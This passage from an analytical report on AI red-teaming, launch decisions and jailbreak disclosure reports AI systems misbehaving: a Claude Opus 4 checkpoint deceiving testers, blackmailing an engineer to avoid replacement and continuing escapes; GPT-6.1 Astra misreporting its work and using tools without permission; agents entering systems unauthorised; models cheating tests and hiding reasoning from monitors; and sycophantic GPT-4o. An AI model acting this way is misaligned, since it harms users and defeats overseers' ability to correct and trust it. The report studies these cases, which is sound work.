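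The studies differ most on timing. The Syracuse researchers blame late testing for much of the resistance and want red-teaming throughout development. Most of Singh and colleagues' interviewees thought it worked best shortly before release, once other checks were complete and everyone knew what the product was for. Both can be right, because late tests are more realistic and early ones leave more time for repairs. A team that can run only one round has to choose between realism and repair time.

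### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing its image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023. He later told Microsoft's board that he worked on red-teaming, but according to Market Realist he had no professional role on Copilot and tested it in his free time. His case therefore shows more about how Microsoft treated a concerned employee than about how it treated its official red team.

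Jones found that harmless requests could produce disturbing pictures. In a letter quoted by WHDH, he wrote that pictures generated from the prompt "car accident" sometimes included a sexualised image of a woman. He reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* gives the timeline. Jones warned the company in December, and it declined to withdraw the tool. In January he posted his concerns on LinkedIn, took the post down when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to, and wrote to US senators. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the board and to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission told the Associated Press that it had received his letter but declined to comment further, Fortune (2024) reported.

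Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's efforts to make its technology safer. It also said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels, according to The Durango Herald. Jones said he had already reported to the office responsible for such matters, so he and Microsoft may have disagreed about which channel was the right one.

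Disagreement about severity is a more likely obstacle than difficulty reproducing the failure. Jones thought the pictures were serious enough to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and Microsoft did not. The broadcaster CNBC repeated his tests and got similar images, so reproducing the failure can't have been the main obstacle. Ownership may have complicated matters too, because Copilot Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft could filter requests and pictures but presumably depended on OpenAI to change the model. Most of this account comes from Jones, and Microsoft may have made repairs he didn't know about.

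### Meta's chatbots and minors

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and in January 2026 the case made some of the company's internal messages public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. In January 2024, around the time Meta released its AI companions, its head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18. Meta's global head of safety agreed, writing that such characters sexualised minors. These warnings were about the product's design and were not strictly red-team findings, but they had to reach the same decision-makers at the company.

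Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accepted part of this advice, according to a colleague's message. He thought Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to the summary of a meeting that February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers would use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

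Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering the company to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited, so the evidence of his views is second-hand.

If Zuckerberg gave that order in early 2024, as Stone says, it didn't work. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, as well as sexual role-play open to users of all ages. Meta may have failed to build the safeguard, or built one that didn't work, but a retest based on the order should have caught either failure. The parental controls are a simpler case because staff identified the risk and proposed a remedy, but lost the argument. Meta removed teenagers' access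 to AI companions nearly two years later, in January 2026, while it worked on a new version.

The lawsuit also revealed results from Meta's own tests. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University and an expert witness in the case, cited tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta hadn't released the product, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If the results kept it from launching, the testing worked as intended, and the 67% figure is a poor measure of what children encountered.

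In March 2026 a jury found that Meta knowingly harmed young users' mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The verdict concerned Meta's social media platforms, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the chatbots.

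### Findings that led to repairs

Accounts of successful repairs rarely give dates, so it is hard to say how quickly the repairs were made, but they do show what helped. The engineers who updated the outdated component in Microsoft's video-processing service knew the cause, had a standard remedy, and didn't have to argue about whether the flaw was harmful. Andrew White's discovery that an early GPT-4 could propose a new nerve agent was much harder to deal with, but he made it while OpenAI still had time to change the model before release.

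One participant in *Organization Matters* worked on a chatbot for psychological therapy and included real users in its testing. When a user showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. It could act at once because it already worked with counselling institutions. The counsellors helped the people in the test, but future users would also need a chatbot that recognised when to call for help. Testing also showed that long psychological questionnaires didn't suit a chatbot. The psychologists who advised the project had seen nothing wrong with them, but users grew impatient, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

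A team working on an app for trying on clothes and make-up met every day to divide up the attacks. Afterwards its testers told colleagues where each problem was and how to fix it. Early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put everyone under pressure. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the director could not overrule Apple, so those findings had more influence than a tester's opinion would have had.

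OpenAI shortened the process further by using GPT-Red's attacks directly in training, so nobody had to persuade a separate team to take on each example. This training made GPT-5.6 Sol far harder to take over with fake working notes than GPT-5.1 had been. The method works best for attacks that a program can generate and score in large numbers, and it would have done little to help the staff at Meta who wanted parental controls.

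## Why developers launch, delay or withdraw a model

Repairs rarely remove every flaw, so before a launch someone at the developer, usually an executive, has to decide whether the remaining flaws are a reason to wait. That person also has to consider what users would gain, what a delay would cost and what rivals are about to release.

### Reasons to release early

Once a model is public, people find failures that no test team imagined. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time, OpenAI found kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks and added monitoring that follows a whole run, then restored limited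 access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. The example supports that conclusion, but the failures appeared during internal use, so it is a better argument for releasing in stages than for releasing to everyone.

Gradual release also gives others, such as schools, banks and lawmakers, time to adapt to modest improvements while the models are still too weak to cause a disaster. If developers worked in secret for years and then released the result, everyone would have to adapt at once. Labenz supported the launch of GPT-4 because he thought it was still too weak to cause a disaster.

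When a developer delays a model, users wait longer for its benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, slowing the whole field by a year could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Holding back one model for three more weeks of testing would do far less harm.

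A cautious developer may also lose customers, revenue and staff to a careless one, and people will then do more of their work with the less safe model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The competition argument has merit, but it could justify almost any launch, since a developer can nearly always name a rival that seems less careful.

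### Reasons to wait

Developers can't undo every mistake a model makes. If a museum's chatbot leaks the answers to a treasure hunt, the staff can write a new hunt by the next morning. But if a model gives someone a workable method for making a nerve agent, that person still has it after the developer repairs the model.

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run and alter it. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman delayed an open-weight model for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported.

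Critics of iterative deployment also object that the public bears the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual release works best when developers deploy often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future models would differ so little. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, developers can learn little from the predecessor about how people will misuse the new ability.

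A developer under pressure to release can also benefit from testing less. Suppose two companies have equally flawed models. One tests for four weeks, finds ten flaws and spends another month on repairs. The other tests for three days, finds one flaw, fixes it and launches. The second company releases its model about seven weeks earlier and has fewer known problems to explain. Customers and investors can't easily tell that its model is more dangerous.

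In March 2025, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, made a related criticism of how OpenAI described its release of GPT-2, a model it announced in 2019. The company first withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released part of it and, months later, the rest. Some researchers at the time suspected a publicity stunt. In a 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI described its caution as excessive and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap.

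Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, said nobody's caution had depended on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. He was more worried about the burden of proof he saw in the post, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern.

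After a week of testing, red-teamers may have a few alarming conversations and a rough success rate, which is enough to justify further investigation but seldom enough to prove that a disaster is close. Under the rule Brundage feared, the developer would launch anyway. If the developer had to show that the model was safe, it would delay the launch until someone had explained the findings. OpenAI did have a point about GPT-2, which turned out to be weak and did little harm. But the company couldn't have been sure of that in 2019, and the delay lasted only months.

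Public use is a good way to find failures that are common and easy to notice and reverse, but not to discover that a model can help with a biological attack. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of failure it is risking, which it may not know until it has tested the model.

### Competition and calls for a slowdown

Some developers' safety policies let them change their requirements in response to what competitors release. In the April 2025 version of its preparedness framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the level of risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy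 allowed it to lower its safeguards in similar circumstances, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger.

That reasoning can be correct for a single company. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards inconvenience honest users and protect few people. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. Each developer also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object but no power to block it.

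In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes dealing with competition by having everyone slow down together. He says he changed his mind about speed partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

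He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models offer plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to accepting regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

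Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone would help preserve the leader's position, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

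Anthropic has since accepted some delays that its rivals did not share. It put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month gap. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it for research on making future models more capable. Outsiders can't tell from an essay when the training would otherwise have begun, but embedded evaluators could check.

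AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented launch mistake was an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

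Results looked good in the prepared tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and in an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas sycophancy affected people who had asked for nothing harmful.

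OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its metrics, and it launched because the users who tried the update liked it. Their reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the update had introduced training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI used the same kind of rating in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in that test.

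The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that launching had been "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

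The testers had noticed something before any users did, and a week spent investigating would have done OpenAI little harm. Supporters of early release can point out that users exposed the problem within days and that OpenAI could reverse the update. The decision was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may often have vague doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI did not publish how often that happens. A company that stopped for every doubt might never release anything, but it could at least ask the doubtful testers to spend another day finding out what bothered them.

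### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test the checkpoint for sabotage and deception. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, Apollo found that the checkpoint deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the checkpoint tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deployment even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

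Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". They thought most of it came from the checkpoint following harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and some had obviously artificial details, such as a firm named "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic reduced this obedience in later training and released the finished model in May 2025.

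Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished version. It relied on similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. The system card still reports such problems in the final model. In a fictional scenario designed to leave it no other way to avoid replacement, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer, doing so in 84% of runs even when its replacement would share its values. The model also tended to continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed one was already under way. Staff noticed late that ordinary training did little to discourage this, so the behaviour largely remained at launch. They considered it no immediate threat because they expected the company's security to prevent an actual escape.

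Apollo's advice concerned a version that the public never received, so Anthropic did not simply ignore it. Anthropic also published the warning when it could have left it out. But the fix called for a retest, and Apollo already had the tests. Repeating them would have shown whether the fix had removed the deception or only the kind that Anthropic measured in its own scenarios. A fault as obvious as the early checkpoint's obedience can also hide subtler ones, because testers who keep running into it have less time to look for others.

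### The models OpenAI held back in 2026

On 7 August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model named Astra showed strong hacking ability in the company's tests. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its preparedness framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes that level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in the framework to pause development if a model reached that level. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and slowed the release.

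OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which added 20% to the computing cost. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and announced that only a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. In AISI's simulations, the model attacked software projects without permission, which raised further concern. OpenAI still released Astra, with the filters and monitoring in place.

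The company was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was reasonable, because much of the document dated from 2023, when such abilities were still theoretical. But when a developer revises a limit just as a model reaches it, people will probably wonder whether the new limit is looser. Anthropic said the same week that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

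In September OpenAI went further and held back an almost finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

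Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff adds that the company would instead work on making its future, more capable models safer. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the two problems that stopped the earlier version.

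The decision matched OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The timing was also convenient, because OpenAI announced the decision the day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI and Altman was due to address the company's annual developer conference. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Another such incident after a launch would have been very damaging, so the company had commercial as well as ethical reasons for caution.

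Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is incomplete because every AI model fails sometimes and nobody has agreed how often is too often. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies make these choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the problem's cause. OpenAI will face that risk with every successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, because its engineers now know which tests the model failed.

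### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

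Researchers at Amazon made the finding behind the order. They got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the company's statement as warning that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new launches.

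Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining Amazon's report with the government and with Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's jailbreak got only into this safety margin.

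Anthropic trained a new filter anyway. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks.

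Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the jailbreak look minor. Its strongest evidence is the comparison with other models, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere without one. FAR.AI's tests, in which Fable's safeguards held, also suggest that the jailbreak was minor. But the government had to act before anyone had compared Fable with other models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports concern in Washington that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. If officials feared that a narrow jailbreak would soon lead to a wider one, a temporary suspension was defensible. Even then, they could have given Anthropic the details immediately, which might have shortened the suspension.

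The dispute also showed that there was no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting one. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools don't, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy for others to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

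OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It postponed GPT-5.6 after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, and announced its release weeks later, in July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

### When findings change the decision

In these cases, the seriousness of a finding was a poor guide to what happened next. Apollo's warning was the most serious, but the developer trained the model further and launched it. Anthropic described Amazon's finding as minor, yet it led to all users losing access to two models. The outcomes differed because the Commerce Department had the power to give an order, whereas Apollo could only advise.

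Inside companies, findings had more effect when testers could compare them with a level set in advance or an earlier model's results. OpenAI had described the "critical" level before Astra approached it, so staff didn't have to persuade anyone that the result mattered. GPT-6.1 Astra had scored worse than its predecessor on tests the company already used. The people who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no such measure, and the existing measurements didn't support their concern. It prevailed only after the public had tried the update.

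OpenAI's decisions also depended on the burden of proof it applied. In April 2025 it launched the GPT-4o update because nobody could say what was wrong with it, but in August it acted because it couldn't rule out a danger that nobody had demonstrated. Under the August standard, the testers' unease would have been enough to delay the GPT-4o update.

Developers also found it easier to delay or withdraw a model when they had another to offer. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a successor. The team that rushed the original GPT-4o through its one-week review had also prepared an earlier version as a fallback. A start-up with a single product and little money would find it much harder to delay or withdraw a model.

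These patterns come from a handful of cases, nearly all of which companies chose to make public. Developers may delay models more often than outsiders know, and may also have launched some over objections that no system card mentions.

### Fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, the debate turned to models that might never be released. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, some models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some staff thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

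According to the sources, developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The sources also said that these models write down less of their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid it entirely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew what releasing the models would mean feared that leaders would put profit first.

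Anonymous accounts like these can't show how many employees hold such views, and frightened people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the cheating that AISI found and GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance support parts of these accounts. The fear that executives will always choose profit fits less well with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the delay in training its next model and said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which supports that point. Some of the employees want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders only products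 built on them. That would prevent criminals from using the models directly, but the companies' staff would still be running systems they struggle to control. Keeping models internal also strengthens the case for testing long before launch, since a model that never launches might otherwise never be tested by outsiders.

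## What happens when outsiders report flaws in released models

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can look for flaws in it, but someone who finds a serious one may have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write about this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the safety organisation that estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models.

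In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) by emailing the safety address the company provides for reporting problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Someone at the company may have read the report and acted on it without telling him.

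FAR.AI can get developers' attention more easily because it tests models for them before release and Gleave knows staff at several companies. But developers still dispute how serious its findings are, decide when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to contact people they knew personally to get findings to the right team, which most outsiders can't do. This is their account, and a developer that disputes the severity of a finding may be right.

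### Where a report can go

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI runs several bounty programmes, and the one that pays the most covers ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the top payout is for exceptional critical findings.

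In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened another programme to the public, for safety problems specific to AI, such as text from an attacker that takes over someone else's agent. The attack has to work at least half the time, so one that worked 18 times in 50, as the museum tester's bedtime story did, wouldn't qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. OpenAI's own staff sort the reports.

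OpenAI has a private programme for reporting jailbreaks, limited to biology. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign an NDA. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. The new reward is less than a third of the top reward for security flaws, but few security flaws will earn the maximum, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less dangerous.

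Anthropic's biology programme has similar terms. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people apply, sign an NDA and can then send reports at any time, for up to $35,000 per new universal jailbreak. They get free access to a version matching Anthropic's latest model and filters, along with the harmful questions a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and has sole discretion over what counts. The programme has grown since August 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) described a top reward of $15,000 and an application deadline eight days away.

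People outside these programmes can report jailbreaks to Anthropic, though the company doesn't clearly promise to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that such people have no safe place to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biology jailbreaks and mentions no application or NDA. The company's May 2026 bounty policy also gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. But Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the scope of that policy, under which it promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days.

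Anthropic's most open reporting channel is for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. It launched the channel after a US government order led it to withdraw Fable in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why the hacking channel is open and the biology channel is closed. Another, better reason may be that software makers can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen within a week.

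SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's bounty rules of October 2025 exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, though Google still encourages people to report them. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty works best for a flaw that an engineer can confirm and fix. Paying for every jailbreak could also be expensive. One of the two critics took part in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and a hundred of them would cost $3.5 million at Anthropic's top rate.

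Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that engineers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their stronger objection is to what Google offers instead. They tried Google's in-product button for marking a reply as unsafe, and got no acknowledgement and no way to track their report. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warns that it may take no action. Google doesn't ask in either place how the jailbreak works, which is what an engineer would most need to know. Google's case against paying for jailbreaks may be sound, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't provide a monitored inbox.

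Meta rewards reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta, Google and SpaceXAI among the companies whose reward programmes exclude jailbreaks. Someone who finds a flaw can also report it to 0DIN, an independent bounty service that lists models from many companies, with different exclusions for each. 0DIN may pay for the report, but it can't make the developer fix the flaw.

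### The price of confidentiality

Developers have a good reason to ask for secrecy while they work on a fix, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it immediately. In ordinary software, coordinated disclosure usually meant a few months of secrecy, during which researchers could still warn others affected.

The NDAs for the biology bounties go further. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Safety Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, replies, findings and communications under NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Users of the forum Hacker News objected that if OpenAI rejects a submission, the person who made it has no appeal and still can't talk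 about it.

Secrecy after a repair is sometimes reasonable. One company's fix doesn't protect another company's model, and a published jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still worked on its successor. But this is also a reason to tell other developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the NDAs leave it unclear whether participants may do so. Anthropic takes a more open position on ordinary security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports.

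Anthropic also expects other organisations to accept a timetable when it reports flaws in their software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets the timelines, with extensions when a repair is unusually complex. A similar policy for biology jailbreaks would have to keep the dangerous details secret for longer, but it could still let testers eventually reveal that a flaw existed and how long the repair took.

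Strict terms can drive away the people a bounty is meant to attract. One Hacker News user with a strong interest in the subject said that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Many jailbreakers publish on X instead, which gives them immediate credit but also makes the method available to criminals. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may prefer to sell it on the black market.

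### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Developers usually grade reports about their own models, often on criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks, which gives them a reason to play down successful attacks. People who report flaws have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring them more money and a better reputation.

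In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that makes the open model OLMo, invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to find ways the model fell short of its documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days. The judges sent most of them back at the first stage of review, usually because a report gave a single example of a failure the institute already knew about, without evidence of a systematic flaw.

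The judges' refusal to accept single examples discouraged participants, so the judges began paying $50 for interesting ones and kept the $500 rewards for systematic failures. But people could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single examples, benefited from the $50 rewards, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to build a proper case, and he left with $2,350 of the $7,400 they paid out.

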